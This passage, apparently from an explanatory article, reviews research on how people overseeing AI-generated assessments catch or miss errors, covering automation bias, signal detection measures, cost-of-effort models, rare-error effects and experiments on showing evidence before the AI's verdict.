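# Human review of AI-generated assessments: how interface design affects whether reviewers catch errors

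## What a reviewer is asked to do, and how to tell whether review works

In human review of AI-generated assessments, a person called the reviewer approves, rejects or corrects an AI system's conclusion about a case before it takes effect. An AI assessment is any score, label, flag or recommendation that the system gives, such as a mark on an essay, a suspicion of cheating or advice to refuse a loan. Some assessments come from AI graders, which are language models that score or label the output of another model or of a person. Organisations employ reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, and in some settings the law requires human review. Whether reviewers succeed is an empirical question, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

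For example, the Duolingo English Test, a language exam taken remotely, uses a model to flag sessions in which a candidate may have copied answers. The model measures how long each key stays down and how much time passes between keystrokes, and from this rhythm it estimates whether the candidate was composing or copying. A trained proctor then watches the recording of each flagged session for signs such as irregular eye movements, and upholds the flag if the recording supports it or dismisses it otherwise (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, *When Machines Mislead*, 2025). The company estimates that the model flags about 1% of candidates who were not copying, and they depend on the proctor to dismiss the flag.

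The designer of the proctor's screen must decide the order in which the proctor sees the evidence (the recording) and the verdict (the AI's conclusion, here "copying"). In a verdict-first order, the reviewer sees the verdict before or alongside the evidence, as happens whenever a flag brings the case to the reviewer. In a judgement-first order, the reviewer studies the evidence and records a judgement before seeing the verdict. Requiring that early judgement is one kind of cognitive forcing, the use of interface steps that make a person think before accepting a verdict. A compulsory delay is another kind.

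The builder also decides how much work it takes to approve or reject the AI's verdict, and what material appears beside it. If upholding a flag takes one click and dismissing it takes a written justification, a tired proctor has a reason to uphold it regardless of what the candidate did. Independent evidence is evidence about the case that is neither the AI's own signal nor a restatement of it. The recording qualifies, but a chart of the keystroke timings that set off the flag does not, however persuasive it looks, because it shows the AI's own signal.

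### Automation bias and its opposite

The study of this problem started in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how people behave when a computer monitors an aircraft for them. They used the name automation bias for people's habit of relying on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors it causes. People commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to report it, and a commission error when they follow a mistaken automated instruction without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it.

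A proctor who upholds a false flag makes a commission error, while one who passes a cheat the model failed to flag makes an omission error. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot correct omission errors of this kind.

The best-known measurement comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's NASA report, eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100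 events, the aid failed to announce six that called for a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six silent events, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Blind faith in the aid explains this poorly, because the aided students afterwards estimated its reliability at about 82%, below its true reliability of 94%.

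Professional pilots did something similar in a flight simulation described in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000). A warning display falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, although they had five other fire indicators they could consult. They then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also tested airline pilots, found that pilots describing their decisions were liable to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared.

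The student experiment's omission result is a clean comparison because both groups faced the same six events, but the 65% has no comparison group because students without the aid had no advice to follow. The students also had to keep an aircraft on course with a joystick, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the experiments, links slack monitoring to conditions in which several tasks compete for the operator's attention. A proctor watching one recording has no such competing task. The 41% and 65% figures therefore show that both errors occur and can be frequent, but they don't estimate how often an essay marker or a proctor will err.

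Reviewers can also rely on the AI too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in their survey of how people use automation, call overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". A reviewer commits disuse by rejecting a correct assessment. Making reviewers warier of the AI may reduce misuse but increase disuse, so researchers who count only one of them can mistake a change in how much reviewers trust the AI for an improvement in their judgment.

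### Four outcomes, two numbers

Suppose an AI system has produced 1,000 yes-or-no assessments, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 50 of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 45 of the 900 right ones. Every decision falls into one of four cells: wrong assessments caught, wrong assessments missed, right assessments reversed and right assessments kept.

| | AI assessment is wrong (100) | AI assessment is right (900) |
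|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer rejects** | Caught error: 50 | Wrongful rejection: 45 |
| **Reviewer approves** | False acceptance: 50 | Correct approval: 855 |

Some studies call false acceptance "undercorrection" and wrongful rejection "overcorrection". The reviewer in the example has a hit rate H of 50/100, or 50%, and a false-alarm rate F of 45/900, or 5%.

Signal detection theory, an account of how observers pick signals out of noise, turns these two rates into a description of the reviewer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The idea is that each assessment arouses some amount of doubt in the reviewer. Wrong assessments arouse more doubt on average, but the amounts vary, so the two sets overlap like two bell curves drawn on the same axis. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of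 the curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer tells wrong assessments from right ones. The criterion, written c, is the amount of doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting, counted from the midpoint between the curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.645. The reviewer in the example therefore has a d′ of about 1.64 and a c of about 0.82. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. A reviewer who rejects at random has a d′ of zero, whatever the value of c.

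The distinction matters for design because an interface can change either sensitivity or the criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed displays and too little viewing time among the things that stop people from noticing relevant cues, and those lower sensitivity. A stern instruction to be careful may only move the criterion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example of a moving criterion in *Beyond Accuracy*, although their reviewers were language models, not people. The models had to accept or reject recommendations, some of which contained an error the researchers had planted. As the researchers attached longer accounts of the checking supposedly done, the models still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a change that anyone measuring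 only caught errors would have missed.

Studies differ in what they count as a hit. Chen and colleagues use the convention above, in which a hit is rejecting a wrong answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Changing the convention leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in one paper can describe the same behaviour as a negative c in another.

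### Why agreement rates say nothing about the value of review

The reviewer in the example misses 50 of the AI's 100 errors and introduces 45 new ones. That leaves 95 errors, only five fewer than without review.

The reviewer also agreed with the AI in 905 cases out of 1,000, or 90.5%. (The final decisions are also 90.5% correct, but only because this reviewer happened to miss exactly as many errors as they caught.) Agreement is the easiest figure for an organisation to get from its logs, since nobody has to know which assessments were right, but this also makes it nearly useless. An agreement rate of 90.5% means that the reviewer rejected 95 assessments, which leaves anywhere from 5 errors, if all 95 were wrong, to 195, if all 95 were right. A reviewer who rejects 95 assessments and catches h errors among them leaves 195 − 2h errors, and h cannot be worked out from the agreement rate. *A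 Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the corresponding distinction formally, separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they tell the situations apart.

A few hypothetical reviewers of the same 1,000 assessments illustrate this. The middle three have the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.64) and differ only in criterion.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right assessments reversed | Errors left | Agreement with AI |
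|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Reluctant to reject (c = 1.35) | 30 | 14 | 84 | 95.6% |
| The worked example (c = 0.82) | 50 | 45 | 95 | 90.5% |
| Quick to reject (c = −0.02) | 80 | 190 | 210 | 73.0% |
| Rejects 95 at random | 10 | 85 | 175 | 90.5% |

The random reviewer has the same agreement rate as the one in the worked example but leaves almost twice as many errors. Catching more errors doesn't guarantee a better result either. The reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 ends up with far more errors than one who approves everything, because right assessments outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and even a modest false-alarm rate means overriding many right ones. If all errors count equally, a reviewer with this sensitivity cannot do much better than 84 errors, wherever they set the criterion. To go lower, they have to get better at telling right assessments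 from wrong ones.

Errors rarely count equally, though. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the best criterion as dependent on the value of each of the four outcomes. In exam proctoring, a false acceptance labels an honest candidate a cheat, while a wrongful rejection lets a cheat go. If an organisation considers a false acceptance five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the reviewer who is quick to reject becomes the best of the five, narrowly ahead of the one in the worked example. Somebody has to make that value judgement before anyone can say whether a reviewer is too lenient or too strict.

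Filling in the table requires knowing which assessments were wrong, which nobody knows in daily work. Researchers therefore use cases with known answers or plant errors among real assessments. Planted errors measure only false acceptance, so the right-hand column requires a separate set of cases that someone has independently confirmed.

### Two standards of success

Even a complete table does not settle what the result should be compared with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) sets out two possible standards. Review succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone or, less ambitiously, if they do no worse than the person would have done unassisted.

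Their own experiment shows that people using an AI can do worse than the AI alone, and can also do worse than people working without it. Forty-eight participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants using it were only about 81% accurate. Once its accuracy fell to 60% or lower, they outperformed the AI but did worse than participants had done on the same recordings before seeing its classifications.

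The 1999 flight experiment had a different result. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it, so the aid helped despite the traps. But someone who always followed the aid would have responded correctly to 88. The students therefore added almost nothing to the aid's performance, even though those without it caught nearly all the events that it failed to flag.

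The largest attempt to apply these standards across studies is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They gathered 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, including only experiments that reported all three necessary results: the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

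On average, humans and AI together did clearly better than the human alone (g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, for tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

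These averages have three limitations. In the comparison with the better partner, 97.7% of the variation between experiments was not sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to how often a particular pairing beats its better member. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour results in which AI helps people, which would inflate the 0.64. Finally, using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline tends to overstate that baseline slightly, because chance helps decide which score is higher.

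Whether the combination did better depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both when the human was better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They conjecture that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

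A more accurate AI can also turn useful review into harmful review, even if the reviewer stays just as careful. The reviewer described earlier, who catches half of the wrong assessments and reverses 5% of the right ones, breaks even when the AI is wrong in one case out of eleven. If a better AI is wrong in only 50 cases out of 1,000, the same reviewer will catch 25 errors and introduce about 48, leaving about 73 where the AI alone would have left 50. There are now fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reverse, so review stays useful only if the reviewer's sensitivity improves or their criterion changes.

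This does not settle whether to keep the reviewer. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparison with the unassisted person as the appropriate test. They also note that a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a few rare but very serious errors.

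## Models of why reviewers accept wrong assessments

The students in the 1999 flight experiment followed most of their aid's wrong instructions, although they had reliable gauges to check them against. This behaviour has at least four possible explanations. Seeing the verdict first may distort how a reviewer reads the evidence. Checking the verdict may seem to take more effort than it is worth, or rejecting it may seem to. Errors may also be so rare that the reviewer stops noticing them. All four can apply to the same person, but they require different changes to the screen, and a change that addresses the wrong one may have no effect.

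### Anchoring and advice

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards the first piece of information they see, whether or not it is accurate. The usual explanation is that people start from the first figure they see and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. For example, a marker who would have given an essay 60 might see that the AI gave it 80, find several faults, and settle on 74.

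Psychologists measure the pull of advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives advice from someone or something else, and then makes a final estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns AI advice in pathology, describes the standard measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

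If the marker first gives the essay 60, sees the AI's 80 and ends at 65, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the marker ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

A judge can give advice a high weight without being biased. *Stuck on Suggestions* treats a weight of 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the judge's own estimate. It cites an average of 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, and calls this a moderate anchoring effect, although 0.54 is very close to 0.5. The 0.5 benchmark is also appropriate only if judge and adviser are about equally accurate. If the AI's typical error is half the judge's and their errors are independent, the best weight for the AI's advice is 0.8.

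The measure also has practical problems. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and its value depends on which cases researchers exclude and whether they limit its range. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a statistical model estimated the weight on advice from a personal AI at 0.55. The weight-of-advice formula gave 0.41 for the same rounds, after the researchers dropped cases where the forecast and advice were close and limited the ratio to between 0 and 1.

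In these experiments, the judge's anchor is their own first estimate. People tend to stick to it too closely, according to the research reviewed in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that they discount advice most heavily when it is far from their own opinion. This is the argument for making reviewers record a judgement before they see the verdict, so that they anchor on their own reading of the evidence instead of the verdict.

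An independent reading is valuable because two judges who make different mistakes can correct each other. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives an example in which a person and an AI are each right in 70% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the pair cannot do better than 70%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right in 91% of cases (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), though somebody still has to work out which one. When the AI's verdict influences a reviewer before they look at the evidence, their mistakes overlap more with the AI's, and the 91% falls back towards 70%.

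Lehner and Yeo also claim too much when they say that any weighted average of two independent judgements is on average more accurate than either alone. If one marker's typical error is 3 marks and another's is 10, a straight average of their marks has a typical error of about 5, which is worse than the better marker alone.

Reviewers who record a first judgement can still change it after seeing the AI's assessment. Sometimes they should, since disagreement from a reliable AI is evidence that they have missed something. But people also move towards advice they have reason to distrust. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments in which people moved their numerical estimates by almost 50% towards advice they considered perfect, and by about 10% even when they considered it bad. It also reports that people become more confident after receiving advice, whether or not they take it, so a reviewer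 who switches from a right answer to a wrong one may be more confident in the wrong one.

Reviewers may also accept wrong assessments because a recommendation can change their preferences as well as their beliefs. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this change as larger for people with less experience or less information about the case. For example, a novice proctor might uphold a flag they doubt because overruling it has come to feel riskier.

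Recording their own judgement also doesn't help reviewers catch mistakes they share with the AI. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) tested yes-or-no decisions and showed participants the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed.

### The cost of checking

An unbiased reviewer may still approve wrong assessments, because checking takes time and usually finds no errors. The numbers in this model and the next are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

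Let p be the probability, as the reviewer believes it, that the AI's assessment is wrong. Let q be the chance that a check would find the error, L the reviewer's loss from passing an error, and k the cost of checking. Approving without a check has an expected loss of pL. Checking costs k and still lets some errors through, for an expected loss of k + p(1 − q)L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

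pqL > k

Suppose L is 100, q is 0.5 and k is 2. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a check saves 5 on average and costs 2, so a sensible reviewer checks. If a better model is wrong in only 2% of cases, a check saves 1 on average and still costs 2, so the same reviewer stops checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 4%.

Over 1,000 cases, the first AI makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches 50. The second makes 20 errors and the reviewer catches none. The false acceptance rate doubles from 50% to 100%, while the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 20. Someone who looked only at the false acceptance rate would conclude that the more accurate AI had led to worse decisions.

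The calculation overstates the benefit of checking because it leaves out wrongful rejections. If the reviewer also reverses 5% of correct assessments, at a loss of 100 each, the average saving at a 10% error rate drops from 5 to 0.5, and checking isn't worthwhile even with the worse AI.

L is the reviewer's own loss, which can be far smaller than the loss to everyone else. Suppose a false acceptance ruins an honest candidate's application, and the full loss is 1,000. At a 2% error rate, a check that takes 2 units of effort saves 10, so it is worth doing. A reviewer who feels only a tenth of the loss saves just 1 by checking, and will skip it. Skipping is then reasonable for the reviewer even though it is bad for the candidate, and telling the reviewer to try harder doesn't change any of these quantities.

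A reviewer's belief about how often the AI is wrong can also fail to update. According to *Right, No Matter Why*, people lose trust in an adviser after a couple of bad suggestions and regain it slowly. But a reviewer who has stopped checking doesn't notice the AI's errors, so they have no reason to lose trust and start checking again.

Under this model, a designer can try to lower k, for instance by opening the recording at the suspicious moment, or to raise q by supplying independent evidence. An organisation can also raise L by holding reviewers accountable for what they approve. Explanations should help only if they make errors easier to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) based their experiments on this reasoning.

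The model is consistent with the flight students' behaviour. They estimated the aid's error rate at about 18% and their gauges were infallible, so if q was close to 1, ignoring the gauges made sense only if the effort of looking outweighed about 18% of the loss from a wrong response. That is plausible in a laboratory, where the loss was small and the students also had to attend to a joystick. However, because k and L are both unknown, the model could fit almost any behaviour after the fact. To test it, researchers have to change one quantity and hold the others constant.

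### The cost of rejecting

Some reviewers check, form a doubt and approve anyway. Let s be the probability that the assessment is wrong, in the reviewer's judgement after whatever checking they have done. Let K be the loss from a wrongful rejection, r the extra effort of rejecting and a the extra effort of approving. Approving then has an expected cost of sL + a, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − s)K + r. Rejecting is cheaper when

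s > (K + r − a) / (L + K)

If L = K = 10 and neither approving nor rejecting takes extra effort, the reviewer rejects whenever they think an error is more likely than not. If rejecting requires a written justification that takes 4 units of effort, the threshold for rejecting rises from 10/20 to 14/20, so the reviewer approves assessments they think have a 65% chance of being wrong. If approving requires a justification that takes equal effort, the two efforts cancel and the threshold returns to 10/20.

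Paperwork does the most damage when the reviewer has little to lose personally. With L and K both at 100, the same justification raises the threshold only to 0.52. With L and K both at 10, the threshold passes 1 if the effort of rejecting exceeds 10, and the reviewer will approve an assessment they know to be wrong.

Effort of this kind shifts the criterion but doesn't change sensitivity, so making rejection easier should increase both caught errors and wrongful rejections. A designer can get the same criterion by making rejection easier or approval harder, but making approval harder requires far more total effort if reviewers approve most cases.

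The two models of effort also interact. Finding an error is worth less to a reviewer who must then do extra work to reject the assessment, so the condition for checking becomes pq(L + a − r) > k. Take L = 10, p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and k = 0.4. With no extra effort for accepting or rejecting (a = r = 0), a check saves 0.5, which is more than k, so the reviewer checks. If rejecting takes extra effort (r = 4), a check saves only 0.3, and the reviewer doesn't check. Making rejection harder may therefore lead reviewers to notice fewer errors, as well as making them less willing to act on those they notice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) started from a similar principle of least effort and found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the corrections.

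### A simulation of when to consult the AI

Lehner and Yeo, who work at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, built a simulation that combines anchoring with rules about when a person looks at the AI's output. Their example is a radiologist who reads scans for cancer. The AI and the radiologist each form an imperfect impression of the same evidence, and each may also have some evidence that the other lacks. The simulation offers five rules:

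1. Accept everything the AI recommends.
2. Accept the AI's confident conclusions, and judge the other cases without it.
3. Accept its confident conclusions, and in the other cases read its recommendation and explanation before judging.
4. Accept its confident conclusions, and in the other cases judge first and then read its advice.
5. Judge every case first, and consult the AI only when unsure.

The radiologist anchors on the AI only under the third rule. When the radiologist judges first, the simulation gives the two judgements equal weight by default.

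Lehner and Yeo scored the quality of decisions on a scale where zero is the radiologist working alone. Accepting every AI assessment scored about 0.041, because they had set the AI to be slightly more accurate than the radiologist. The second rule, under which the AI decided about 65% of cases, reached 0.078 when the AI and the radiologist tended to err on different cases. Adding explanations improved decisions further on average, but it also led the radiologist to miss cancers they would have caught alone, because an explanation had supported a wrong answer. The fifth rule also gave good results and limited the harm from errors that a later inquiry could blame on the AI.

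Lehner and Yeo chose the 42 settings behind these results for illustration. They also assumed anchoring, so the simulation can't show that it occurs. The six published runs don't isolate the effect of order, because none uses the fourth rule, the natural comparison for the third. The runs also leave out the reviewer's effort, which would count against the fifth rule because it requires a person to work through every case.

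Their treatment of blame is relevant to the cost models, because a reviewer's L does depend on the chance of discovery as well as the harm. In their illustrative figures, inquiries uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of the cancers found thanks to it. A radiologist who passes a false all-clear may face an inquiry when the patient falls ill, while a proctor who upholds a false flag may never hear of it again.

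### Rare errors

When an AI is reliable, reviewers are looking for rare errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after a long run of correct "no" answers, people stop searching too soon to find a target.

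Some of these misses are response errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had twenty young adults search 1,400 displays each for a tool among other objects, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. When half of the displays had a tool, people without the key missed 10% of tools and people with it missed 4%. The figures were 19% and 10% when a tenth of the displays had a tool, and 31% and 10% when a fiftieth did. People had often seen the tool but pressed "no" out of habit.

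This suggests that an undo button could be a simple remedy for reviewers who click through easy cases quickly. But in later experiments with harder searches modelled on luggage X-rays, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even though they could correct their answers and had to slow down.

Specific kinds of error can be far rarer than errors in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. An AI grader that is wrong on one essay in twenty may misread irony in only one in two thousand, and a reviewer who catches most of its usual mistakes may still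 miss most of those misreadings.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the rarity of targets affects people's detection of them, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift in criterion of 1.80 on the Hedges' g scale (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

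A shift in criterion is not always a mistake. Suppose a person reports a target whenever one is more likely than not. If the share of images containing a target falls from half to 1%, that person should require evidence 99 times as strong, measured in odds, before reporting one. The rejection model likewise predicts that a reviewer will require stronger evidence before rejecting an assessment as the AI improves. The shift becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with cancers and weapons.

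It is also unclear how far these results apply to reviewing AI assessments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers seldom learn. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found many misses, so feedback isn't essential to the effect. But other researchers have found the opposite effect when people sort items into categories without feedback. As one category becomes rare, people expand it to include more items. A reviewer who sorts AI grades into acceptable and unacceptable might therefore start rejecting sound ones as errors become rare. The 30% miss rate comes from visual search, so it isn't a reliable estimate for essay marking.

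Long sessions may add to the problem through vigilance decline, the fall in detection as a person spends longer watching for something. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. A scan or an essay stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, but the reviewer can still stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after one in four searches whether their thoughts had been on the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets often added little to their predictions of misses.

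Dewis and colleagues do not say that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because the statistical models they compared often fitted almost equally well. They relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and did not control when it happened, so their claim that it causes the misses is stronger than their design supports. If they are right, shorter sessions and more varied work should help reviewers.

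*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies and only one helped. That remedy was to insert short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. The equivalent for reviewing AI assessments is a burst of planted errors, with reviewers told immediately which ones they missed.

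### Where the models disagree

The models make different predictions about what a change to the interface would do to false acceptances:

| Change | Anchoring | Cost of checking | Cost of rejecting | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the verdict | Fewer | Fewer, if it makes the reviewer study the evidence | No change | Fewer, if the reviewer is now choosing between common categories |
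| Make the evidence quicker to inspect | No change | Fewer | No change | Little change |
| Make rejecting as easy as approving | No change | Somewhat fewer | Fewer, but more wrongful rejections | No change |
| Plant frequent errors, with feedback | Little change | Fewer | Fewer, because the reviewer starts with more doubt | Fewer, but more wrongful rejections |

If reviewers catch more errors when they have to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, that is only weak evidence that the AI's verdict had been anchoring them, because the extra step also makes them look at the evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have every reviewer open the same evidence for the same length of time and vary only whether the AI's verdict appeared before or after it. Skipped checks could not explain any difference that remained.

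When assessments are numerical scores, the spread of reviewers' scores can help show why they accepted a wrong one. Suppose an essay deserves 60, the AI gives it 80, and a hundred reviewers give it an average of 75. They may all have started at 80 and adjusted too little, in which case their scores will cluster around 75. Or 75 of them may have left the 80 alone without reading the essay, while the other 25 read it and gave it 60. Reviewers who adjust too little need to see the essay before the AI's score, while those who skip the essay need a reason to read it.

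Logs can help researchers distinguish reviewers who are reluctant to check a flag from those who are reluctant to reject it, because only the second group opens the recording. If asked privately, a reviewer in the second group may put the chance that the flag is wrong at 65% and still uphold it.

Rarity and the effort of checking are harder to separate, because both predict that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Raising the stakes while keeping the error rate fixed would help, because a large enough reward for catching errors should solve the problem if skipped checks are its only cause. In visual search, rewards that favour rare targets do improve detection, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that frequency has more influence than reward when the two conflict. Warnings were not enough either in Fleck and Mitroff's study, where people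 were told before each set of trials how common targets would be. Eye-tracking suggests that skipped checks explain only some of the misses. Dewis and colleagues cite studies in which people missed some rare targets because they never looked at them, which resembles a skipped check, and others because they looked straight at them and dismissed them, which doesn't.

In practice, the models conflict most over whether reviewers should have to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. If anchoring is the main problem, this step is worth requiring in every case. If the main problem is that reviewers avoid effort, those with a reliable AI have an incentive to enter a careless first answer and wait for the AI's verdict. Comparing reviewers' first answers with those of people who work on the same cases without an AI would show which is happening. If the reviewers' first answers are much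 less accurate, they are not making a serious attempt, and the step adds work without providing a second opinion.

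## Experiments on whether evidence or verdict comes first

Researchers have tested whether reviewers make fewer errors when they judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict rather than after. The results vary with how often the AI was wrong and what the researchers told reviewers about it.

There are two alternatives to a verdict-first design. In a judgement-first design, the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the verdict. An evidence-first design lets the reviewer study the case without the verdict and without having to commit to an answer. It can impose a delay before showing the verdict, reveal it when the reviewer clicks a button, or never show it. Only the judgement-first design records what the reviewer thought unaided, and it also gives the reviewer an answer to defend.

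### Delays, buttons and first answers

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test of cognitive forcing, asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and pick a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one with less carbohydrate.

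In the verdict-first designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one hid the suggestion behind a button, and another made people wait 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. In the third, a judgement-first design, people answered alone and could then revise. Some participants worked without any AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the verdict-first designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these meals with the verdict-first designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without an AI found it in 49%, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with the verdict-first designs.

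Forcing made no difference to accuracy over all meals (57% against 56%), and both groups did worse than the AI alone. People in the forcing designs accepted fewer of the AI's bad suggestions, but the averages imply that they also made less use of its good ones. Given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when it was right, against 72% for the other group.

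The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Schlicker and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for requiring an independent first assessment, but its results support a 30-second wait just as well.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex and, on average, trusted and liked them slightly but not significantly less. The people who most liked and trusted the system they had used did worst when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between a design's popularity and its effectiveness. A simpler possible explanation is that people who trust an AI tend to accept its mistakes, whatever the design.

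Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher half, forcing cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, but the evidence is thin because both became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower). Only the higher half liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

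A more recent experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of recording a judgement. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice was to treat the silence as disengagement and call on pupils at random. One group of 80 answered before seeing the advice, and another 80 saw it first. Both groups could then revise their answers, so they had the same number of chances to get it right.

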